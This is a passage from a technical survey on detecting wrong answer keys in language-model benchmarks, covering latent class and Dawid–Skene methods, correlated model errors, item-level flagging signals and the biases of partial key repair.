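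Applying the method to a response matrix of 1s and 0s avoids that limit but changes what the ranking measures. The hidden category is then whether the key is right, and the method ranks models by *a* − *r*, their accuracy on items with a correct key minus their rate of agreement with the key where it is wrong. A ten-point difference in *r* counts as much as a ten-point difference in *a*, even if only 5% of the key is wrong, so this ranking can differ from a ranking by true accuracy.

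An early method built specifically for language models also ranks them without a key. Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, took models three at a time and let each one judge the other two by how closely their answers matched its own. If two of the models both rank the third last, it loses the round. One version discards losers as it goes, while a slower one compares every trio and gives more weight to judges that win more often. The worst model is sure to lose if

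its accuracy < sum of the other two accuracies − 1 − *m*,

where *m* is the largest share of items on which two models give the same wrong answer. For leading models this guarantee is nearly empty. If two models score 90% and 88%, it covers only a third model below 78% − *m*.

The experiments went better than the guarantee suggests, at least for long answers. With 40 models and 3,000 news articles to summarise, the slower version scored 0.89 on rank-biased overlap, which compares two rankings with extra weight on the top places and equals 1 when they are identical. Treating the most common word pairs in all the summaries as the reference scored 0.81. On simulated multiple-choice tests where the best model was 70% or 90% accurate, the trios did no better than treating the most common answer as the key. When there were few options, every method did very poorly because weak models often made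 the same mistakes and their matching answers counted as votes for each other.

### Ratings on a scale

For open-ended tasks, evaluators often ask several language models to rate each answer from 1 to 5. Dawid–Skene can combine these ratings but ignores their order, so it must estimate separately how often a judge gives a 2, a 3 or a 4 to an answer that deserves a 5. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) replaces the confusion matrix with a model in which a judge's rating tends to rise with the answer's quality. Each judge has a reliability, which determines how sharply the rating rises, and a set of thresholds, which allow for lenient or strict use of the scale. On a 5-point scale, this model needs 5 numbers per judge for each criterion rated, compared with 20 for Dawid–Skene.

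Ahn tested AGORA on summaries, dialogue responses and translations, using 100 random panels of five judges, and measured the rank correlation between the combined scores and human ratings.

| | Dawid–Skene, 50 items | AGORA, 50 items | Dawid–Skene, all items | AGORA, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (1,600) | 0.514 | 0.545 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| Dialogue (360) | 0.702 | 0.728 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
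| Translations (19,725) | 0.420 | 0.450 | 0.438 | 0.439 |

AGORA's advantage requires an ordered scale with at least three levels and is largest when there are few items. Ahn proves that the advantage disappears on a two-level scale if both methods' assumptions hold. AGORA therefore suits tasks marked against a rubric but not multiple-choice letters, which have no order. Simpler methods also do well with little data. With 50 items, averaging the ratings after dropping the judge that agreed least with the others beat Dawid–Skene on all three benchmarks. GLAD beat Dawid–Skene on two of the benchmarks with 50 items but on none with the full data.

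### Three different outputs

In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues distinguish the labels these methods infer from the accuracies of the annotators. For a leaderboard, a third output is the order of the models. An editor repairing an answer key needs a probable answer for each item, a developer assessing a model needs its accuracy, and a buyer choosing between two models needs only their order. Dawid–Skene supplies all three, a majority vote supplies answers directly, and the trio method supplies only an order. Jaffe and colleagues' results for two-option questions show how much independence each output requires.

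| Output | Independence required |
|---|---|
| Order of the models by balanced accuracy | Between every two models |
| Accuracy of each model | Between every two models if the share of each right answer is known, otherwise among every three |
| Probable answer to each item | Among all the models at once |

In each case, more than half of the models must also be better than chance. Ranking the models requires the weakest assumptions, because misjudging how common each right answer is rescales every model's score in the same way. The probabilities for individual items are the most fragile, because they multiply evidence from all the models, and any dependence between the models makes them too extreme. An inferred answer can be right even when its probability is far too high, so the answers are safer than the probabilities as suggestions for a human checker.

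### The penalty for being right alone

These methods judge each model by its agreement with the others, which puts a model that is better than the rest at a disadvantage. When that model is right and most of the others are wrong, its answer looks like a mistake.

Majority voting is the simplest example of this effect. Suppose three models with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70% answer two-option questions and make independent errors. The best model agrees with the majority on 87% of items, and each of the others does so on 79%. Scoring the models against the majority answer therefore lowers the best model's score by 3 points and raises each weaker model's score by 9, so the best model's lead shrinks from 20 points to 8.

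Dawid–Skene avoids this bias when its assumptions hold. It still marks the best model down on some items that only that model answered correctly, but it also gives the model credit on some items it got wrong, and these errors cancel out on average. With three models and enough items, the agreement formula recovers accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70% exactly.

The balance fails when the weaker models share mistakes. Suppose five models take a four-option test of 1,000 items. On 950 of them, the models' errors are independent, and the best model gets 92% right while the others each get 90%. The remaining 50 are trick questions that the best model gets right and on which the other four all choose the same wrong option.

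| | Best model | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 92.4% | 85.5% |
| Accuracy if the trick answers count as right | 87.4% | 90.5% |

On the trick questions, the four votes for the wrong answer multiply its odds by 27⁴, or about 530,000, compared with 34.5 from the one vote for the right answer. Dawid–Skene would therefore accept the wrong answer and rank the best model last. Adding a correct answer key as a sixth rater would not help, because its vote would multiply the right answer's odds by only 57, which is far too little. The algorithm would then count the key's correct answers to 50 questions as errors.

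The inferred answers form a new key that is wrong on 5% of items. The four weaker models give the key's wrong answer on all of these items, and the best model gives it on none. This is the extreme case of the reversal condition, so the weaker models' five-point gain on these items easily exceeds the best model's two-point lead on the rest.

Even without a shared misconception, it is hard to reward a model for being the only one that is right. With four options there are only three wrong answers, so if all four of the other models are wrong, at least two of them must agree. Their two votes multiply the odds of that answer by 27², or 729, which outweighs the best model's factor of 34.5. When answers are free-form numbers and every wrong model gives a different one, the best model's answer is the most probable, but its probability is only about 24%. A new model that surpasses all its predecessors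 faces this problem on the items that only it answers correctly.

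## When models make the same mistakes

Latent class models and the Dawid–Skene algorithm both assume conditional independence, meaning that models' errors are unrelated once the true answer is given. Language models often violate this assumption because their training data overlap and the same questions are hard for them. Their shared mistakes can make the estimated error rate of the answer key much too high or too low, often with no sign of this in the data.

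### How shared mistakes distort the estimates

If two models are wrong on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the items and err independently, they are both wrong on a share *p*₁*p*₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the general formula

share with both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' mistakes. It is 0 when they err independently and 1 when they are wrong on exactly the same items.

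Take the two-option test on which model A has a true accuracy of 90%, model B 85% and the key 95%. With independent errors, A and B are both wrong on 1.5% of the items and agree on 78%. Now suppose that they agree on 83%, while their accuracies and their agreement with the key stay the same. They must then both be wrong on 4% of the items, which takes a ρ of only 0.23. The agreement formula gives

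(2*a*_key − 1)² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.66 = 0.687,

so the key's estimated accuracy is 91.5% and *e* comes out at 8.5% instead of 5%. A's estimated accuracy rises from 90% to 93.4%, and B's from 85% to 88%. The formula treats all the extra agreement between A and B as a sign that both are accurate. Models that accurate should agree with a good key more often than these two do, so the key looks worse than it is.

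The estimate of *e* is instead too low when a model shares mistakes with the key, for example because it trained on labels from the same annotators. Suppose that A and B still err independently of each other, but A repeats the key's wrong answer on 40% of the key errors instead of 10%. A and the key then agree on 89% of the items, and the estimate of *e* falls to 3.2%. A's estimated accuracy is 91.6% and B's is 83.6%, so A's true lead of 5 points appears to be 8. Since both kinds of sharing can occur on the same benchmark, the estimate is not a reliable upper limit on *e*.

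Probabilities for single items are even more sensitive to the assumption of independence. In the four-option example, three models chose B against the key's C, and B had a probability of 0.97 if their errors were independent. If the models are so alike that the two weaker votes add nothing to the strongest, the key's vote outweighs theirs and the probability of B drops to 0.31. An editor would change the key at 0.97 but not at 0.31.

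Real panels fall in between. In this example, the key is more likely than the panel to be right once all three models give the same wrong answer on roughly 3% of the items. If the models made errors independently, that share would be 0.07%.

### Several explanations for the same data

The agreement rates of 83%, 86% and 81.5% do not require a key error rate of 8.5%. Each row below reproduces all three exactly.

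| Correlation between A's and B's mistakes | Key error rate | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5% | 93.4% | 88.0% |
| 0.23 | 5.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| 0.38 | 0% | 86.0% | 81.5% |

More items would make the agreement rates more precise but would not help determine which row is correct. The last row assumes a perfect key, and the error correlation it requires is typical of language models.

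Medical statisticians have known about this problem since at least 1985, when Pamela Vacek extended the Hui–Walter model to dependent tests. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, write that clinicians rarely if ever consider independence realistic. An analyst who allows for dependence must also choose the right form of it. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the wrong form biases the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with few tests the usual measures of fit may not distinguish it from the right one. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports from earlier simulations that telling the forms apart is typically very difficult with ten tests or fewer, even though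 the competing models give substantially different estimates.

More raters and more items probably make it easier to tell the models apart, but a response matrix with 90 models can still have this problem. Many of the 90 will be versions of one another, and adding models also increases the number of possible patterns of dependence.

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, fitted the independence model using only the results of three hearing tests on 666 subjects. They could compare the model's estimates with the truth because a gold standard had established each subject's real hearing status.

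| | Latent class estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Share with impaired hearing | 54% | 42% |
| Test 1: sensitivity | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| Test 2: sensitivity | 76.2% | 62.5% |
| Test 3: sensitivity | 89.8% | 75.1% |
| Test 1: false positive rate | 12.9% | 40.1% |
| Test 2: false positive rate | 13.3% | 36.0% |
| Test 3: false positive rate | 31.2% | 53.7% |

The model made all three tests look far more accurate than they were, and its estimates for individuals were even worse. It gave each of the 207 subjects who tested positive on all three tests a 99% probability of impaired hearing, but only 63% had it. It gave the 162 who tested negative on all three a probability below 1%, but 23% had it. With only three tests, the model still fitted the data perfectly, so Pepe and Janes could reject independence only because they had the true diagnoses.

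Their working paper concludes that nobody can endorse such results as scientific. The journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, is milder and asks researchers to justify their assumptions about dependence, partly with biological knowledge of how the tests work. For language models, the equivalent would be knowing what each one was trained on, which developers seldom publish.

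Other work is more favourable to the independence model. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated two tests influenced by the same unmeasured factor and found that ignoring the dependence generally caused little bias when the factor's effects were moderate. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found more bias but concluded that assuming independence is still much better than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard.

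That second conclusion may not hold for answer keys, which are usually much more accurate than a medical test. In the two-option example, treating the key as perfect puts *e* 5 points too low. Assuming independence puts it 3.5 points too high if ρ is 0.23, and 5.5 points too high if ρ is 0.39. With a fairly accurate key and closely related models, the latent class estimate can be further from the truth than treating the key as perfect.

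### Hard items that look like wrong keys

Tests can be dependent even when they work in completely different ways. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that every test's sensitivity may depend on the severity of a patient's condition. The equivalent on a benchmark is item difficulty.

A two-class model divides the items into two groups on which the AI models behave differently, and the analyst labels one of the groups "key errors". In the earlier example of 10,000 items, the three-model calculation found a key error rate of 5%. A perfect key would produce the same table of misses if 500 of the items were so hard that A got 10% of them right and B and C got 20%, so the right-or-wrong scores alone can't distinguish the two cases.

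Most benchmarks contain both hard items and wrong keys. Suppose one has the following mixture, with independent errors inside each row:

| | Share of items | A matches the key | B and C each match the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| Hard items | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Key errors | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The two-class calculation gives a key error rate of 11.7%, more than twice the true figure. It also puts A's accuracy on sound items at 94% instead of the true 90%, because it excludes from the sound group many of the hard items that A missed.

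With more than three models, an analyst can fit a third class. That would solve this invented example, but real items vary in difficulty by degree, so a fourth and a fifth class may keep improving the fit. The analyst still has to decide which of the low-scoring classes contains the wrong keys. The models' actual answers can help, because strong models should converge on one other answer when the key is wrong, while their wrong answers to a hard item are more likely to scatter. Trick questions also make models converge, though, so convergence is only a reason to check the item.

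*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) comes closest to measuring this confusion. The study collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The models tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.60 to 0.69, even after correcting for a tendency of all the models to guess too close to a million.

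As they note, shared knowledge, the wording of the questions and errors in the key would all produce this pattern. They audited the key and flagged 5.5% of the items as possible errors. Removing those items changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%, so most of the shared error had some other source. However, these were fairly small models, and their answers were often off by a factor of more than 100. The best current models make fewer mistakes of their own on most benchmarks, so wrong keys will account for a larger share of the items they miss in common.

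### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. It used stored answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, and the other with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. The average across all pairs of models was 42% on the first leaderboard, where picking wrong options at random would give about 13%, and 60% on the second, where it would give 33%.

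Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, weaker models scored too high and stronger ones too low. This real data shows that models can lose marks for answering correctly when the others, including the one used as the key, are wrong.

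The study calculated those agreement figures by taking the official key as the truth, so it counted a shared mistake whenever the key was wrong and two models both gave the right answer. Suppose two strong models both contradict the key on 7% of the items, and on 3 of those 7 percentage points the key is wrong and both models are right. If the models agree by chance on a third of the remaining 4 points, their apparent agreement on errors is (3 + 1.33) / 7, or 62%. Key errors could therefore explain part of the high agreement among the most accurate models.

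Known connections between models can't explain all of their shared mistakes. A Google model and a model from the company Writer both missed about 22% of the four-option questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. An analyst who treated them as separate raters would in effect count the same rater twice.

A panel study with a better standard of truth avoids most of this difficulty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to read pairs of sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The truth for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

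effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation),

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 for the nine models. However many similar models joined the panel, the total could not exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, barely more than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli simulated nine independent voters with the same individual error patterns as the real models, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. The real panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If the models' errors were independent, the expected rate would be about 0.02%. Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than the plain majority, at 70.7%. On two other language tasks, it scored within a percentage point of the majority vote, lower on one and higher on the other, and the two tied on a fourth test.

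Kohli also tried to separate difficulty from other causes by grouping items by how much the human annotators disagreed. This measure of difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 13.5% with finer groups. Difficulty could still account for more, because the items people disagree about may not be the ones that are hard for models. The distinction doesn't matter for a latent class model, since either cause violates its independence assumption.

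The items came from a dataset built to study human disagreement, and a model that adopts a reasonable minority reading counts as wrong. This probably inflates the number of shared errors but doesn't fully explain them. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the intended choice is fixed, the panel was right 93% of the time and was still worth only two independent votes.

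### Asking one model many times

Some evaluators query a single model several times per item and treat its verdicts as if they came from separate raters. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Yichi Zhang and Ignacio Martinez of Google tested this practice with seven open-weight models, three prompts and two sets of items, 42 settings in all. Each model judged ten times whether a response to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, and human labels served as the correct verdicts.

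A model that accepts a wrong response once usually accepts it every time. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, the correlation between repeated verdicts ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Zhang and Martinez then fitted the standard latent class model, which treats the ten verdicts as independent. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong responses that a model accepts, missed the value computed from human labels in all 42 settings. It also underestimated the sum of the two error rates every time, typically by 31 percentage points. Most items had either zero or ten acceptances, and if the verdicts were independent, only an accurate judge would be this consistent.

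One alternative is a beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own probability of acceptance, drawn from one distribution for right responses and another for wrong ones. The model adds one unknown parameter, the correlation between verdicts on the same item. Three verdicts per item are then too few to determine the parameters, four can leave two different solutions, and five are enough for almost all possible parameter values.

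On the balanced set, the new intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the human-label value in 19 of 21 settings, or 90%. That is a great improvement, but the intervals averaged 53 points wide, compared with 4 points under the standard model. On the harder set, the intervals contained the human-label value in only 12 of 21 settings. In seven of the nine misses, the judge was no better than chance, which the method assumes never happens.

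Very high correlation remains a problem even for a working judge. In simulations where the two error rates added up to 25% and the correlation was 0.75, adding verdicts hardly helped. With ten verdicts per item, the beta-binomial estimate was still 10 points too low, and its intervals contained the true value 56% of the time.

The statistical model also uses only the count of acceptances, so it treats the raters as interchangeable. That suits ten answers from one AI model, but ten models with different accuracies need one of the more general methods.

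### Adding dependence to the model

The most direct remedy is to add a covariance for each pair of raters that may share mistakes, which is the second term in the formula for joint errors. Three raters provide no spare equations for estimating these covariances, and Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, describe how the extra terms can leave more unknowns than the data can determine. *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001) gives four tests as the minimum for a classical analysis and uses prior knowledge when there are fewer.

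Four raters give six spare equations, but they also form six pairs, and each pair can have one covariance on sound items and another on key errors, which adds twelve unknowns. Five raters give 31 equations for 31 unknowns, but that count leaves out mistakes that three or four raters may share. In practice, the analyst has to decide beforehand which pairs are dependent. A benchmark analyst can at least start with models from the same family and pairs like the one Kim and colleagues found.

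A latent trait model needs fewer extra unknowns. It gives every item a position γ on a hidden scale, and each rater responds to that position with its own strength:

probability of a positive result = Φ(*a* + *b*γ),

where Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The values of *a* and *b* differ between raters and between the two classes. If *b* is 0, the rater ignores the hidden scale. On a benchmark, γ could represent difficulty. The model would then treat many items that all the models miss as hard and not as wrongly keyed, but it could make the opposite mistake and explain away real key errors.

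The multivariate probit model is more flexible than the latent trait model. It treats each rater's yes or no as the result of an underlying continuous score and estimates the correlation between every two scores, separately in each class. It can therefore represent two AI models that are closely correlated and a third that is barely correlated with either. Cerullo and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated medical data, and the probit model did better overall. The latent trait model handled data that had the simple correlation structure it assumes, but when some pairs were much more closely correlated than others, it sometimes did worse than a model that assumes independence. Language models from a few large families are likely to have such uneven correlations.

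When nobody knows which raters are dependent, another option is to include many dependence terms and use priors that pull each term towards zero unless the data support it. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) evaluate this approach for medical tests in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*.

All of these models require an assumption, so an analyst without trusted answers should report *e* under several assumptions. Recalculating *e* with error correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 between the AI models takes little work. If *e* ranges from 8.5% down to 0%, as it nearly does in the two-option example, readers should see that range before any corrected score.

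### Choosing models that differ

Using one model from each developer does little to reduce shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models from five families as they judged claims to be true or false. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models judged true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under a second method of reading the models' judgements. Both methods used the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, so the exact numbers may not apply to ordinary benchmark scores.

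The formula for joint errors explains the small effect. Its first term depends only on how often each model is wrong, so if a less closely related model makes more mistakes, that can cancel the benefit of its lower correlation. A latent class model can account for the first term because it assumes independent errors, so a lower correlation helps it more than it helps a simple check by a second model. But a correlation of 0.26 is still above the 0.23 that raised the estimate of *e* from 5% to 8.5%.

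Kohli's panel shows the same limit. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families reduced the effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best models were wrong on many of the same items. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies. Halving the average correlation would give the nine models about 3.5 effective votes, but nobody has found a reliable way to do this. Removing near-duplicates is still worthwhile, if only because it prevents a family with twenty entries from outvoting all the others.

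Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some shared mistakes without trusted answers. They ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted a false claim, whichever one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is a minimum for the rate at which both accept a false claim. The actual rate can be much higher, because the test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A low share is therefore not proof that the models rarely make the same mistakes.

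### Checking some of the items

Trusted answers for even a few items provide information that the other remedies lack. In *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters*, Albert and Dodd (2008) combine data from patients whose true condition doctors have verified with data from patients who have only test results. The verified cases make it easier to choose between statistical models of how the tests' errors are related. According to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, a summary of their research, verifying even a small percentage of cases makes the estimated error rates insensitive to which relationship the analyst assumes. The verified cases can be a random sample, or the chance of verification can depend on the test results if the analysis accounts for this.

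Checking items on a benchmark shows directly how often two models are wrong together, and it rules out some of the competing explanations. If experts check 100 random items from the two-option test and find no wrong keys, they can reject both the 8.5% and the 5% row of the table. Such a sample would occur by luck about once in 8,000 times if the 8.5% row were correct, and about once in 170 if the 5% row were. Telling 5% from 8.5% takes several hundred checks.

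Zhang and Martinez measured the benefit by revealing the human labels for 10% of their items. In the 35 settings where the judge was better than chance, the average error in the estimated share of right responses fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. They chose the labelled items to have nearly the same proportions of right and wrong responses as the whole set, so a simple random sample would help somewhat less.

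On the other 90% of the items, the labels lowered the chance that the method ranked a right response above a wrong one from 81% to 75%. This happened because, with few labels, the method sometimes inferred incorrectly whether acceptance was a sign of a right response or a wrong one. A small checked sample can correct the estimate of how many keys are wrong, but someone still has to examine the suspicious items to find out which keys those are.

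## Finding and repairing individual wrong answers

Experts rarely have time to recheck every item in a large benchmark, so they need to know which ones to examine first. The response matrix is a good guide because strong models match the key more often than weak ones on most items, but tend to match it less often than weak ones when the key is wrong.

### When strong models do worse

Suppose a weak model gives the right answer to a four-option question 40% of the time and a strong model 95% of the time, and both spread their mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. If the key is right, they earn the point at those same rates. If the key lists a wrong option, they earn the point only by choosing that option, which the weak model does 20% of the time and the strong model 1.7%.

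The item–total correlation measures this pattern. It is the correlation between the models' results on one item and their total scores.

| Model | Total score | Item with a right key | Item with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| C | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| D | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| E | 50% | 0 | 1 |

Here the correlation is 0.87 for the item with a right key and −0.58 for the other.

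Truong and colleagues also use two signals that compare items. The tetrachoric correlation measures whether models that get one item right tend to get another right. It treats each 1 or 0 as showing whether a hidden continuous score passed a threshold, and estimates the correlation between the two items' hidden scores. An auditor averages an item's correlations with all the other items. The scalability coefficient adds up an item's covariances with all the other items and compares the total with the variation that chance would produce.

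None of the three should be negative on a benchmark where one score sums up each model's ability. If the chance of success on every item rises with that ability, a model that gets one item right is more likely to get any other right. A negative value means the item doesn't fit this description, and a wrong key is only one possible reason. AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, has an item that asks for a story about a scheming "bird", slang for a woman. Models that didn't know the slang and wrote about real birds got better marks. A sound item can also have a negative correlation if it needs a skill that models good at the rest of the benchmark tend to lack.

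Truong and colleagues tested the approach on nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. For each benchmark, reviewers examined the 50 items with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations. Doctors reviewed the medical questions, and a native speaker reviewed a set of Thai school and finance exams. In one Thai question, scanning software had apparently misread the numeral seven as a three, so none of the options was correct. The reviewers confirmed flaws in 84% of the flagged items (42 of 50) on one benchmark and in a smaller share on each of the other eight.

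No single signal finds every flawed item. Vendrow and colleagues had already marked 88 of 997 GSM8K items as ambiguous or wrongly keyed. Each of the three signals placed many of the 88 near the top of its list but found few more further down, and the signals missed different items. Reviewing every item that any signal flagged eventually found more flaws than reviewing only those that all three flagged, but it found them more slowly at first.

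The signals also need many models, preferably unrelated ones. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which the makers of a new benchmark may not have.

### A rising curve against a falling one

Land and Bikel fit a curve to each item that gives the chance that a model of a certain ability matches the key:

chance of matching the key = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*s*(θ − *b*)).

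Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, *s* is the steepness of the curve, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The curve shows the chance that a model matches the key, which is near *c* for very weak models and approaches *d* for very strong ones. On a sound four-option item, *c* is about 0.25, because weak models guess, and *d* is close to 1. If the key is wrong, *d* should be close to 0, so the curve falls from about 0.25 towards 0.

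Estimating *d* for every item and checking those with the lowest values works poorly in practice, because the estimates don't rank the items well. Most estimates bunch together at the top, with 12,357 of 19,164 above 0.999, and the fitting software sometimes converges to a bad solution. For one item with a plainly wrong key, it estimated *d* at 0.73.

Land and Bikel therefore fit each curve twice, once with *d* forced to 1 and once with *d* forced to 0. The software chooses the other three item parameters freely each time. The item's score is the difference in average log-likelihood, a standard measure of how well a curve fits:

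score = log-likelihood with *d* = 0 − log-likelihood with *d* = 1.

A positive score means the falling curve fits better. Because the score is an average over models, even a small value can be strong evidence. With 114 models, a score of 0.05 means the observed results are about 300 times as probable under the best falling curve as under the best rising one.

The method uses estimates of the models' abilities to find wrong keys, but wrong keys could distort those estimates. To limit this, Land and Bikel first estimate abilities from 16,300 items whose results broadly follow the models' overall order. They then hold those abilities fixed while fitting the curves.

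The method was applied to 114 models and seven benchmarks. Three consist of factual multiple-choice questions, and the other four require choosing the best of several responses. The table compares the method with simpler ways of ranking suspect answers.

| Items ranked by | Share wrongly labelled, top 100 | Share wrongly labelled, top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the two fits | 98% | 95% |
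| Disagreement among the ten best models | 89% | 91.5% |
| Low correlation with the models' other results | 98% | 88% |
| Low estimated *d* | 95% | 87% |
| Disagreement among all models | 80% | 73.5% |

The comparison of fits found 190 wrong labels in its top 200, and simply counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key found 183. An auditor without statistical software therefore loses little by counting. Counting can even work better when few models are available. With only seven, 75% of the labels in its top 100 were wrong, against 71% for the comparison of fits.

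These percentages come from the verdicts of GPT-5.4, a language model that read other models' arguments for and against each recorded answer and decided whether the answer was wrong. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models on the panel, but removing it barely changed the order of the suspect items. A greater concern is that if strong models share a misconception, GPT-5.4 may share it too, and the table would then count a correct recorded answer as wrong. Land and Bikel also read the most suspicious items themselves, except those in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

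Six of the 165 GPQA items had positive scores. Land and Bikel assume that the keys for those items are right, because experts had validated them. On such trick questions, weak models seem to guess while strong ones converge on the same wrong option. A positive score is therefore a reason to check an item's key, but never enough to justify changing it.

By GPT-5.4's judgments, the detector also misses about four in ten flawed items. It gave positive scores to 874 items, and GPT-5.4 judged 81% of those, or about 710, to have a wrong label or no clear best answer. GPT-5.4 judged the same of 3% of the items without positive scores, which is roughly 550 more.

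### Items on which all models agree

The correlations and the curves both depend on differences between models, so neither works on an item that every model misses. Land and Bikel had to remove 27 items on which every generative model rejected the recorded answer. They read all 27 and found that 22 had a wrong label and the other 5 had no clear best answer.

On some benchmarks, many of the items that every model misses are correctly labelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* examined ImageNet photographs that all 66 classifiers tested got wrong. People who relabelled the images found a wrong label on 61% of them, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Auditors should therefore treat these items as a separate group and check them early. Deleting them all without checking would remove some of the hardest correctly labelled items from the benchmark.

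Land and Bikel also removed about 1,650 items on which every generative model matched the key. If any of those keys are wrong, all the models gave the same wrong answer, and the response matrix contains no evidence of the error.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can also review an item directly by reading the question and judging the key. This doesn't require a panel of other models, and the reviewer can read stored answers to look for grading faults. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions with their keys and some sample answers from other models, and report that it identified flawed items with 98% precision. The test was easy because leading models already solved nearly all GSM8K questions and most of the flaws were grading faults, such as the rejected "$7.00". A reviewer that can't solve a question is much less useful for judging its key.

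In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tested language models as label reviewers on four datasets where the label records whether one text is consistent with another. They asked four models about each item, using four differently worded prompts, and averaged the probabilities. The averaged answers disagreed with about 182 of 640 labels. Two of the researchers then judged the disputed items without seeing the original labels or the models' answers, and found that 84 of the labels were wrong.

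The panel was therefore right in slightly less than half of the disputes. Each item has only two possible labels, so automatically replacing every disputed label would have removed 84 errors and added about 98. The panel's confidence was still a useful filter, since over two thirds of the original labels were wrong where it gave the opposite label a probability above 95%. The human judgements were also uncertain, with the two researchers agreeing on about 76% of items before discussing their differences and 93% afterwards.

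### The errors that models share with the key

Nahum and colleagues accepted every label the panel agreed with, so their error rates of 6% to 21% leave out any mistake the panel shared. Many audits save work this way, but checking only disagreements can make a model's score less accurate, even if the checkers never make a mistake.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the key is wrong on 50 of them, so *e* is 5%. A model matches the key on 874 of the 950 items where the key is right. On the other 50, it answers 28 correctly, gives the key's wrong answer on 20 and gives a different wrong answer on 2. Its wrong-key agreement is therefore 40%. Experts check the 106 items where the model disagrees with the key and correct all 30 key errors among them.

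| | Points from sound items | Right answers on the other 50 that earn a point | Repeated mistakes that earn a point | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original key | 874 | 0 | 20 | 89.4% |
| Repaired key | 874 | 28 | 20 | 92.2% |
| Perfect key | 874 | 28 | 0 | 90.2% |

The original score was 0.8 points too low, and the new one is 2 points too high. The repaired key has fewer errors, but the 20 that remain are the ones that favour this model. In general, this kind of repair leaves a score inflated by *e* × *r*, here 5% × 40%.

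A model that had no part in selecting the items doesn't get this advantage, and it loses a point whenever it correctly answers one of the 20 uncorrected items. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, GPT-4 and PaLM2 were on the panel. Under the corrected labels, GPT-4 moved up from third to first and PaLM2 from sixth to third. Selection may explain some of this, but probably not much, because GPT-4o wasn't on the panel and its accuracy rose by 9 points, nearly as much as GPT-4's 10.

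Using more models to select items for review helps, because an error then stays hidden only if every model repeats it. Models may still all repeat an error if they have memorised the key or trained on similar labels.

### The chlamydia dispute

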